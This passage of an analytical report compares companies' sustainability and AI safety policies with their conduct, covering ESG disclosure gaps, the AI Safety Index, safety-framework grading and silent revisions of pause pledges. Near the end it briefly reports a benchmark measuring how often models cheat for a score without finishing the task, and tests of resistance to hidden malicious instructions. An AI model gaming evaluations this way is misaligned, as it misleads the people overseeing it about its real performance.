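Shareholders could do some of this monitoring. *Bridging the ESG Credibility Gap* (Cepêda, Monteiro and Aibar-Guzmán, 2025) compares what 3,465 listed companies disclosed with how they performed between 2009 and 2023. The gap was smaller where long-term institutional investors owned more of the shares, and larger where short-term ones did. Its examples of long-term investors are pension funds and mutual funds, and its examples of short-term ones are banks and insurers. These labels are debatable, since a life insurer may hold shares for decades and some mutual funds trade frequently.

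Earlier studies of institutional investors and greenwashing had mixed results. Institutional ownership was associated with less greenwashing among 1,925 large companies in several countries, but with more of it among heavily polluting companies in China. Another Chinese study measured visits instead of ownership, and found less greenwashing at companies whose sites institutional investors had visited. That makes sense, because an investor who visits one of Merrow's plants might notice the bypass pipe, which even an owner of a tenth of the company wouldn't learn about from its annual report.

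Governments can also require companies to report. In *When Sustainability Reporting Becomes a Strategy*, a second study of 3,465 companies, Cepêda, Monteiro and Aibar-Guzmán (2026) examine two European Union directives on sustainability reporting. They find that disclosure and performance match more closely under the directives, and conclude that regulation can produce more than symbolic compliance. They also find larger gaps between disclosure and performance at companies with higher profits and market values. They think these companies use disclosure as an inexpensive way to manage their image.

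The result is encouraging, but the average company appears in only about four of the fifteen years, and the statistical model doesn't fully remove lasting differences between companies. European companies may therefore differ from the rest for reasons other than the directives. The EU adopted the newer directive in December 2022, and the first reports under it covered 2024. Because the data end in 2023, they can show how companies prepared for that directive but not how they complied with it.

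A smaller gap between disclosure and practice doesn't always mean that conduct has improved, either. If Merrow's lawyers read a new directive and delete the sentence about monthly meter reviews from the website, the company's disclosure will match its practice better, but its plants will use the same amount of water. Investors would still be better off, because the disclosure would mislead them less. The EU has since reduced the number of companies the newer directive covers, which may allow a better test of whether reporting law was keeping the gap small. If it was, the gap should widen again at companies that no longer have to report.

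### Strict rules and local knowledge

In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (2014), a theoretical paper about sustainability standards, Frank Wijen argues that strict, easily checked standards can close the gap between policy and practice without narrowing the gap between means and ends. He calls a field opaque when outsiders can't easily see what people do or work out which practices lead to which results. Standard-setters respond with precise, uniform rules, strong incentives and approved best practices. Companies then comply, but the rigid rules also stop them from adapting in places where the approved practice doesn't work.

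Suppose a supermarket tells Merrow to fit the same low-flow nozzles at all five plants, which make equal amounts of drink. An inspector can check in an afternoon that the nozzles are fitted. At four plants, they save half a litre of water per litre of drink. The fifth plant washes an older kind of bottle that the nozzles don't get clean, so the staff run the rinse twice and use 0.2 litres more per litre of drink than before. All five plants comply, and Merrow's average saving is (4 × 0.5 − 0.2)/5 = 0.36 litres per litre of drink.

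The supermarket could instead ask each plant to save water in whatever way suits it. Suppose a manager who takes this request seriously can save 0.6 litres, and one who doesn't will save nothing. If n of the five managers take it seriously, Merrow saves 0.6n/5 litres on average. With three, that is 0.36 litres, the same as under the strict rule. The looser request saves more if four or five managers take it seriously, and less if only one or two do.

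Wijen suggests that standard-setters can get more of the benefits of flexibility by writing separate rules for different kinds of site, teaching people how the whole system works, and trying to get them to adopt the goal as their own. The new staff in Tilcsik's study had adopted their policy's goal in this way. But an inspector can't see whether a manager has adopted a goal, and a manager who wants to do nothing can always say that local conditions are special.

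Merrow's problem can be solved because its water use is easy to measure. The supermarket could set a limit in litres, check the meter against the water bill and let each plant decide how to stay within the limit. A supplier's effect on river life is harder to measure, as is whether workers feel safe reporting an injury, so an inspector may have little to check except whether people followed the rule.

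## What AI safety scorecards reward

Artificial intelligence (AI) is among the most opaque industries, in Wijen's sense. Outsiders see little of what happens inside the companies that build the most capable models, and even those companies don't know which precautions would prevent the worst accidents. Campaigners and researchers have nonetheless started grading the companies on safety, and much of the material they grade is text.

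### What a safety framework promises

The most important of these texts is a developer's safety framework, its policy on limiting severe risks from its models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies pledged to write one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve companies that had published a framework and six that had made the pledge but not published one.

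The core of a framework is a conditional promise. A developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and sets a level at which it would become serious. It tests each new model for that ability and promises stronger safeguards if the model reaches that level. Some developers have also promised to pause if they can't make the safeguards work.

Meta reported in 2026 that it could not rule out that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack. It therefore classed the model as high risk. It then added safeguards, judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower, and released the model. Meta had set the risk levels and made both judgments itself.

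### How the AI Safety Index works

The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth and latest edition came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. Five are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three are Chinese (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek), and one is French (Mistral).

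The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mainly from what the companies had published, along with news reports and the results of public tests. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. They arranged the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and gave it to seven outside reviewers, most of them university researchers in machine learning or AI policy.

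Reviewers graded only the domains in their area of expertise and gave each company one letter grade per domain. The Institute set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could give most weight to outside testing and another to bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws). The Institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, with a plus or minus worth about 0.3. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

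| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
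| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future models that match or exceed human abilities. The published grades appear to be rounded down, since Anthropic's 2.66 counts as a C+, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-.

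### Documents, procedures and results

The Institute groups its indicators by subject. In the next table, this report sorts them by what a company would have to do to earn credit. Several indicators could reasonably go in another column.

| Domain | Documents and pledges | Procedures known mainly from company reports | Results and conduct that outsiders record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 6 | 0 |
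| Current harms | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Governance | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Information sharing | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 13 | 8 |

The documents include the frameworks themselves, whistleblowing policies, and published descriptions of how a model should behave. A company's legal structure may not belong in this column, because although a charter that puts safety before profit is a text, a court might enforce it.

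The procedures include testing models for dangerous abilities, watermarking their output and monitoring them during use inside the company. Reviewers learn about most of these from the company, but a detailed account is harder to fake than the single sentence about meter reviews on Merrow's website. In its report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes, among many other tests, 108 short-answer questions about laboratory protocols, and gives the scores of 19 people with doctorates for comparison. Inventing all of this would require many employees to keep quiet. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also ran some tests. Still, Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing remains inside the companies. The companies also decide what result would count as dangerous.

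Only four indicators in the last column measure how models behave. These are public safety benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that outside researchers maintain. The other four concern major safety incidents, military work, the treatment of whistleblowers and lobbying on AI laws. The Institute added the indicators on incidents and military work in 2026, so the Index now depends a little more on what outsiders can observe.

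By simple count, 22 percent of the indicators depend on what outsiders record. The OECD classed 30 percent of ESG metrics as outcomes, though the two sortings follow different rules. Counting also misleads because the six domains have equal weight but different numbers of indicators. If reviewers weighted every indicator in a domain equally, documents would make up

(0 + 0 + 4/4 + 1/4 + 3/4 + 8/10)/6 = 0.47

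of the overall score. Procedures would make up 36 percent and outsiders' records 17 percent. The reviewers didn't have to weight indicators equally, so these figures describe the evidence in front of them better than the way they used it.

### What a signature earns

Five of the ten information-sharing indicators concern pledges, reporting schemes or the Index itself. The Institute records whether a company has:

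- filed a report under the G7's Hiroshima process, a voluntary questionnaire about AI safety and governance
- signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI
- signed the Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework
- answered the Institute's own survey
- endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it

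The Institute organized the October 2025 statement, so this indicator comes close to rewarding companies for agreeing with the rater. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, but none of the five American companies' leaders did.

At the bottom of the table, signing a pledge or code adds almost nothing to a company's grade. Z.ai answered the survey and signed the Seoul pledge, though it has not published the framework it promised. It got a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud, which had done none of the five. Mistral signed the European code and the Seoul pledge and got a D-, the same as DeepSeek, which had also done none.

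It may earn more near the top. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each done four of the five. Google DeepMind got a B- even though the reviewers considered it uncooperative on policy and it publishes neither its system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) nor a detailed description of how its model should behave. The four items may have helped, and so may its chief executive's frequent public warnings about AI.

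### The arithmetic of a letter grade

Because the overall score averages six domains, raising a grade by one full letter in one domain adds about 0.17 points. This is too little to change the order at the top, where Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 and OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27. But it is enough to move Mistral past DeepSeek, which leads it by 0.14, or Alibaba Cloud past Z.ai, which leads it by 0.01.

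A company's letter grade can also change when its score barely moves. OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+ in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), then scored 2.28 and got a C in July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C, though one passage of the Institute's own report still gives OpenAI a C+. If four reviewers graded each domain and one of them raised OpenAI's grade by a third of a letter in one domain, the domain score would rise by 0.3/4 = 0.075 and the overall score by about 0.013. Two such changes would have been enough to keep the C+.

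Some companies could raise their scores just by publishing a document or answering a survey. Mistral has no safety framework and got an F in that domain. If it published one that earned a D, as xAI's did, it would gain up to 0.17 and move from last place to just ahead of DeepSeek. Google DeepMind could publish its system prompts and a description of its model's intended behaviour. If that raised its information-sharing grade to a B+, the same as Anthropic's, it would gain 0.6/6 = 0.10 and remain third. Alibaba Cloud might pass Z.ai just by answering the survey.

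For a rough upper limit, suppose xAI rewrote its documents so well that it matched Anthropic's grades for safety frameworks and information sharing, the two domains with the most document indicators. Those two grades would rise by 1.7 and 2.3, which would raise its overall score by 4.0/6 = 0.67, from 0.65 to 1.32. It would move from an F to a D+ and tie with Meta for fourth place. It would probably gain less in practice, because reviewers who dislike a company's conduct may also distrust its documents, and because the information sharing grade also depends on lobbying.

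Meta's recent improvement may be a milder case. Its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 between the two editions after it published a more detailed framework. But it had also tested its models more, both internally and with outsiders, so the framework doesn't explain the whole increase.

The web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists ways each company could raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Companies could meet nearly half of the 30 recommendations mainly by publishing or rewriting a text, such as a whistleblowing policy or a more precise set of risk thresholds. Others would take more than modest effort, such as the recommendation that xAI build a substantial safety team.

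Even a written commitment is easy to make only if the company doesn't intend to keep it. A company that sets a measurable threshold might one day have to hold back a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Restoring an unconditional pledge to pause might raise a company's framework grade by a third of a letter, adding about 0.05 to its overall score. Merrow's bottle-washing machines appear to have cost less per point.

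### Grading the text alone

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit research group SaferAI, graded only the frameworks. They drew on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to write 65 weighted criteria, such as whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept. They scored twelve companies on each criterion from 0 percent, if the framework doesn't mention it, to 100 percent. A company that "may consider" an action gets less credit than one that commits to it. The criteria form four equally weighted groups, which cover how the company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process.

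The researchers published a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company can look up which passage lost it points. This makes the scores easier to check, but it also helps companies pursue higher ones. The Institute, by contrast, keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33. The Emirati company G42 scored 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. The median was 18 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. ESG raters that sell advice have a similar conflict of interest, though this doesn't show that the researchers favoured G42.

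Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company achieved on each criterion and calculated that a framework combining all these practices would score 54 percent. They conclude that companies could do much better without inventing anything new. A company could also raise its score just by copying text from other companies' frameworks. The largest gap is in governance, where the combined framework would score 75 percent and the median company scores 20. Since governance counts for a quarter of the total, a company at the median that copied the best passage on every governance criterion would gain (75 − 20)/4, or about 14 points. Its total would rise from 18 to about 32 percent, just behind OpenAI, even if it had not yet appointed a risk officer or hired an auditor.

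Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They take each framework at face value, so they may overrate a company that breaks its promises and underrate one that does careful work without writing it down. Their criteria also check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could earn points for a danger threshold set so high that nothing would reach it, or for an auditor who lacks the expertise or independence to give real assurance. They graded Anthropic on a May 2025 version of its framework, which it replaced in February 2026.

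Stelling and colleagues scored only the companies' frameworks because a framework is a lasting commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did only once. Large companies also publish far more than small ones, so a broader comparison would reward them for volume. Scoring only frameworks can change the ranking. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, covers research and other practices, and gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because Meta describes specific threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases that leave it free to decide later.

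Scoring a company's text is useful because it encourages the company to write commitments that someone could later check. An outsider can't catch a company breaking a promise to use water "responsibly" or to keep AI risk "acceptable", and Stelling and colleagues mark down such vague wording. Their scores are a reasonable measure of how much a company has exposed itself to being caught breaking a promise, but not of how safely it behaves.

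### What restrains box-ticking, and what permits it

A company that wants points from LSEG can look up the weights and calculate which policy to write first, but the Index provides no such list. Its reviewers can ignore a document they consider empty, and sometimes did. One dismissed the safety commitments signed by companies without frameworks as "generic and used only as a reference". Reviewers also marked Meta down on whistleblowing because its record didn't match its policy.

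Incident records help for the same reason, since a better framework would not remove them. xAI got an F for current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs.

Leaving grades to reviewers' discretion also has drawbacks. A company can't tell exactly why it lost half a letter grade, and two reviewers may treat the same lack of information differently. When reviewers found no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some saw nothing to evaluate and others gave weight to the absence of complaints. Detail can also impress experts. Reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies', and its grade rose from C+ to B- between the two editions even though they criticized Anthropic for weakening its pledge to pause.

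The larger weakness is that the Institute can't independently verify what companies tell it, and says it has to assume their official reports are truthful. The grading sheet on the Seoul pledge lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", with Anthropic's own survey answer as the source. That answer may well be right, but the reviewers couldn't check it from inside the company.

The survey can also discourage honesty. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its own internal use of new models. It admitted that outsiders had finished some tests only after the models were in broad use inside the company. The Institute now recommends that OpenAI assess those risks earlier. This is good advice, but companies that said nothing about the timing avoided that criticism. Refinitiv created a similar incentive when it gave companies half marks for not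 disclosing information.

Tests run by outsiders are harder to satisfy by publishing a document. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks of how AI models behave when they carry out tasks on their own. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, one benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without completing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Yet two other Google models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they were reading.

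A policy could change those benchmark scores only by changing the models. But developers can train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer outside that test, so benchmarks are open to ratings management too. The Index's reviewers saw good results on its four benchmarks as little more than proof of basic functionality.

### Why AI developers want good grades

Unlike ESG ratings, the AI scorecards have no established link to share prices or loans. Stelling and colleagues mention investors as possible users of their scores but expect reputation to matter most when a company is hiring or dealing with regulators.

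Recruitment gives AI developers rather different motives from Merrow's. They compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety and can read a framework critically. Once hired, they also see how the company behaves. An engineer who has to carry out an empty policy will discover within months that it is empty and can leave, whereas an investor may never find out. This should make symbolic compliance less attractive, at least to companies that want such people.

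Politics may have the opposite effect, because lawmakers who believe that companies already regulate themselves have less reason to impose stricter rules. The American chemical industry had a similar reason to start Responsible Care after Bhopal. A developer with this motive needs its safety policies to convince legislators, who have less time than its own engineers to find out whether the policies work.

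Business customers are another audience for scorecards. A bank that builds a service on another company's model may inherit some of the risk, so it could use a grade to choose a supplier.

These pressures are evidently weak for some developers. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the Institute's survey, although it had only 35 questions. One of them, xAI, had answered for earlier editions. Its grade for information sharing fell from C to D, but that grade also depends on its policies and public statements, so the missing survey may explain only part of the fall. Kiesel and Schnitzler's sources measured how much low ESG ratings harm companies, but no study of these scorecards has yet done the same for AI developers.

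The law gives developers a separate reason to write frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, and the European code of practice requires its signatories to give theirs to regulators. The Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of what looks like a response to scorecards is therefore probably legal compliance.

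SB 53 also makes empty promises riskier, because a developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation, and a million dollars is a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing. Still, a developer that copies a rival's firmest commitment to gain points also gives California a commitment to enforce. The developer's lawyers will prefer "may consider", even though Stelling and colleagues would give that wording a lower score.

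## How AI developers' policies compare with their conduct

Nobody seems to have interviewed the people at AI companies who deal with scorecards, as Slager and Gond did for ESG ratings. Evidence that scorecards influence developers therefore has to come from what the companies did after each scorecard was published.

### Who answers the survey

The clearest change is that more developers now answer the AI Safety Index's survey. For the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the Future of Life Institute sent 85 questions to six companies. Only xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project. The institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists three companies that answered for the July 2025 edition, and five answered for each of the two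 editions since.

| Edition | Companies graded | Companies that answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | xAI, Zhipu AI | 33% |
| July 2025 | 7 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | 43% |
| December 2025 | 8 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | 63% |
| July 2026 | 9 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | 56% |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all answered the latest survey, after none of them answered the first. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that taking part shows the companies care. He has an interest in saying so, and answering a survey is one of the easiest ways for a company to respond to a rater. The survey also shrank from 85 questions to 35 over the same period.

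Points were probably not the main reason companies answered the survey. In the first edition, a company that ignored it lost one grade step, about 0.3, in one of the six domains. That lowered its overall score by 0.3/6 = 0.05 points, too little to change any company's rank. A company may care more about the row on the published scorecard that shows who answered.

xAI answered the first three surveys and skipped the fourth. Whatever its reasons, answering once evidently doesn't commit a company to answering again.

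### What became of the Institute's requests

Whistleblowing policies are a better test than the survey because the Future of Life Institute asked for a specific document. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company that had published its policy, according to the *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). Anthropic had published only fragments, which the Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) describes as a commitment in its safety framework and a comment on its progress in carrying that out. By December, Anthropic had given the Institute more details and promised a public version, which it had published by the July 2026 edition.

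That order of events is consistent with the Index having had some influence, but developers also faced pressure from elsewhere. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* sets out a separate campaign that asked for the same thing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. OpenAI's policy dates from 2024, so the Index's July 2025 edition can't have prompted it.

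Companies did not meet many of the Future of Life Institute's other requests. In December 2025 it urged Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish whistleblowing policies, and none had done so by the next edition. It urged Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to answer the survey, and only Meta did. It also asked Anthropic for quantitative danger thresholds and OpenAI for measurable ones, and repeated both requests in July 2026. There are too few requests to be sure, but developers seem more willing to answer questions than to accept limits.

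Another scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, gives less reason to think that grading steadily improves disclosure. The index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, grades developers on what they reveal about their models. Transparency improved at first, then declined in the third edition. In announcing that edition, Stanford (2025) warned of secrecy about training data and environmental impact. Harder questions or a different set of companies can account for part of such a decline. Still, developers determined to earn points would have had a strong reason to keep their scores up.

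### What would show that a scorecard caused a change

To show that the Index changed a company's behaviour, a researcher would need to know what the company would have done without it. They could compare graded developers with similar ungraded ones before and after the first edition. Internal emails would also help if a lawsuit made them public.

The Institute could also test its influence with a randomized experiment. In July 2025, six of the seven companies it graded had not published a full whistleblowing policy. Suppose it had asked three of the six, chosen at random, to publish one. If those three published and the others didn't, the probability of that match by chance would be 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. But only one of the six actually published, and it would have had a one-half chance of being among the three even if the request had no effect.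 With so few companies, an experiment could detect only a very strong influence.

No study seems to have applied any of these methods to AI developers. The Index may well have hastened Anthropic's policy and Meta's survey answers, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Broken, revised and inadequate promises

An outsider can compare a developer's policy with its conduct without knowing why the developer adopted it. What the comparison shows depends on whether the promise was broken, weakened, or kept but ineffective. Suppose Merrow promises that an auditor will check the water meters at every plant each year. If no auditor ever comes, Merrow has broken its promise, and a lasting breach is policy–practice decoupling. If Merrow announces that audits will happen every three years instead, it has weakened the policy but can still comply with the new version. If the auditor comes every year but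 never notices the bypass pipe, Merrow has kept a promise that doesn't work. This becomes means–ends decoupling if Merrow learns about the pipe and keeps the same audits.

Companies that signed the Seoul pledge promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Two of them, Z.ai and Mistral, still had not done so by June 2026.

Most complaints about the leading developers concern revised promises. A revision is silent if the company materially changes a published commitment without identifying the change in its own account of the revision. The company hasn't broken a promise, since the new text applies, but anyone who relies on its summary will think the old promise still stands.

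### Measuring silent revision

For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, except for three that could no longer be retrieved, and anything the developers had published about their revisions. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments from one version to the next across twelve revisions. xAI made four of these revisions and published no account of any of them, which left eight for measuring how often developers changed commitments without saying so.

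A change is material if it affects the commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Zhu ranks "must" and "will" as more binding than "aim to", and "aim to" as more binding than "may".

Suppose Merrow changes "we will audit every meter" to "we may audit every meter". The change is announced if Merrow's summary explains that audits are now optional. It is partially announced if the summary mentions only "an updated approach to audits", because a reader learns where to look but not what changed. It is silent if the summary doesn't mention audits at all. With M material changes, of which S are silent and P partially announced, Zhu calculates two rates:

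strict rate = (S + P)/M and lenient rate = S/M

The eight revisions contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both kinds, is 64 percent, and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30 percent. Strict rates for individual revisions range from 48 percent for one of Google DeepMind's to 86 percent for Microsoft's. If Zhu counts whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate falls to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

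A longer explanation doesn't necessarily identify more of the changes. When Anthropic moved to version 3.0 of its framework in 2026, it explained the revision in more than 14,000 words but announced only 28 of 86 material changes. It never mentioned removing a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. For most of its other revisions, Anthropic has published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit.

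In its first framework, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The second framework leaves outside testing to the company's discretion, and OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes doesn't mention this. Google DeepMind once defined a danger threshold by AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In the next version, it referred only to "historical rates", and it described its revised definitions as "sharpened".

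California's SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. The strict rate was 60 percent in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but there is no sign that it reduced silence. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each change and its direction.

### Which changes stay silent

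Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75 percent, the developer weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the binding part of the framework. Developers also added 173 new commitments, more than half of them from Meta and Anthropic. If these additions are included in the total, the share falls to about 48 percent.

On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52 percent of strengthenings (28 of 54). Zhu argues that structural secrecy, in which specialists each see only their own part, would cause the summary writers to miss changes of both kinds. Meyer and Rowan's account and Brunsson's both predict that an organization will describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens, so Zhu reads the difference as decoupling rather than structural secrecy. Zhu doesn't infer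 intent to deceive, since the summary writers may simply be proud of the new commitments.

The evidence for this interpretation is thin. On the lenient reading the difference nearly disappears, since developers did not mention 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings. They were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention. Microsoft, for example, went from discussing its framework every six months to every twelve and described this as "adjusting the update cadence".

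Much of the difference also comes from Google DeepMind, which announced none of its 23 weakenings clearly but did announce 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without it, the strict rates are 65 percent for weakenings (107 of 164) and 59 percent for strengthenings (22 of 37), a gap of only 6 points. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, but several of those seven contained four or fewer strengthenings, and in one the gap was 2 points.

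Zhu uses "decoupling" loosely, because the study compares a developer's framework with the developer's description of it. Neither text shows whether the developer ran the tests it promised.

One of Anthropic's Claude models first coded all 710 commitments, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the commitments independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 and agreed well with Zhu about which changes were material. Agreement on whether a change was announced was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. All three models belong to the Claude family, so they may share mistakes, and 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's own frameworks.

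The lenient rate is especially sensitive to judgment. It fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The best-supported finding is that readers often can't tell from a developer's summary exactly what has changed. It is much less certain how many changes the summaries miss completely.

### Pledges to pause

The best-known revisions were mostly announced. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. Zhu quotes several of the old and new clauses:

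| Revision | Earlier text | Later text | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pause scaling or delay release if safety procedures can't keep up | Act promptly to bring interim risk down to an acceptable level | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No exception for what competitors do | May adjust safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without them | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay while it has a significant lead over competitors | Yes |
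| Meta, 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Yes |

Meta's change is smaller than it looks, because Meta had also told staff in the earlier text to use safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate. The third version of Google DeepMind's policy lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The second version did not include this comparison.

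Anthropic said of its 2026 change that it wanted the commitments it could carry out alone to be "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and that other risks needed action by the whole industry. It also said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher danger levels. The argument has some force, because less careful competitors might take the lead if Anthropic stopped alone, and a pledge that no management would honour falsely reassures outsiders.

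But a pledge to pause matters only when a company has a reason not to pause, and the main reason is that it would lose ground to competitors. The new clause applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. When several companies release comparable models within months of one another, none of them could meet that condition. One of the Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

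Conditional promises also have a logical weakness, because two developers who each promise to pause if the other does will both keep their promises if neither pauses. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would act only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None of them said what would trigger the pause or who would decide when it ended.

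These are mostly promises that developers openly revised, so they aren't policy–practice decoupling. The revisions bring policy closer to practice in one respect, because a developer that never meant to stop alone now has a policy that matches its intention. But the public has lost the protection that the old wording offered, assuming the developers would have honoured it.

### What OpenAI's framework lets it do

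A developer whose policy is permissive enough has little need to revise it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) analyses what OpenAI's April 2025 framework would permit. It uses a method from design research that looks at how strongly an object pushes people toward or away from an action. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents entry. The paper sorts the framework's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage or merely allow something.

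Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requests, but does not require, tests for three kinds of dangerous ability (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself). OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards, and can reject its recommendations or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions and is the main check on him. OpenAI also dropped its "medium" risk level, saying it had played no part in operations. Coggins and colleagues interpret this as encouraging OpenAI to release models with a medium ability to help cause severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

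Some of these findings depend on a strict standard. One reason given for saying that the framework demands nothing is that it is only a PDF file, but by that test no written policy could demand anything. The fines under SB 53 also give the text some force. Another criticism is that the framework gives no priority to 21 of the 24 categories in a general catalogue of AI risks, but those include job losses and unfair discrimination, which a policy about catastrophes wouldn't normally cover. The framework also allows the release of a medium-risk model without extra safeguards, which isn't quite the same as encouraging it.

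The finding about the chief executive is more important because he could reject every safety recommendation without OpenAI breaking its framework. Such rejections would never show up as a gap between policy and practice. The analysis doesn't show that he has ever overruled the group.

### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the US government on matters such as testing, security and marking AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024.

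The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13 percent, or 4 of 30. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, and earlier signatories generally did better.

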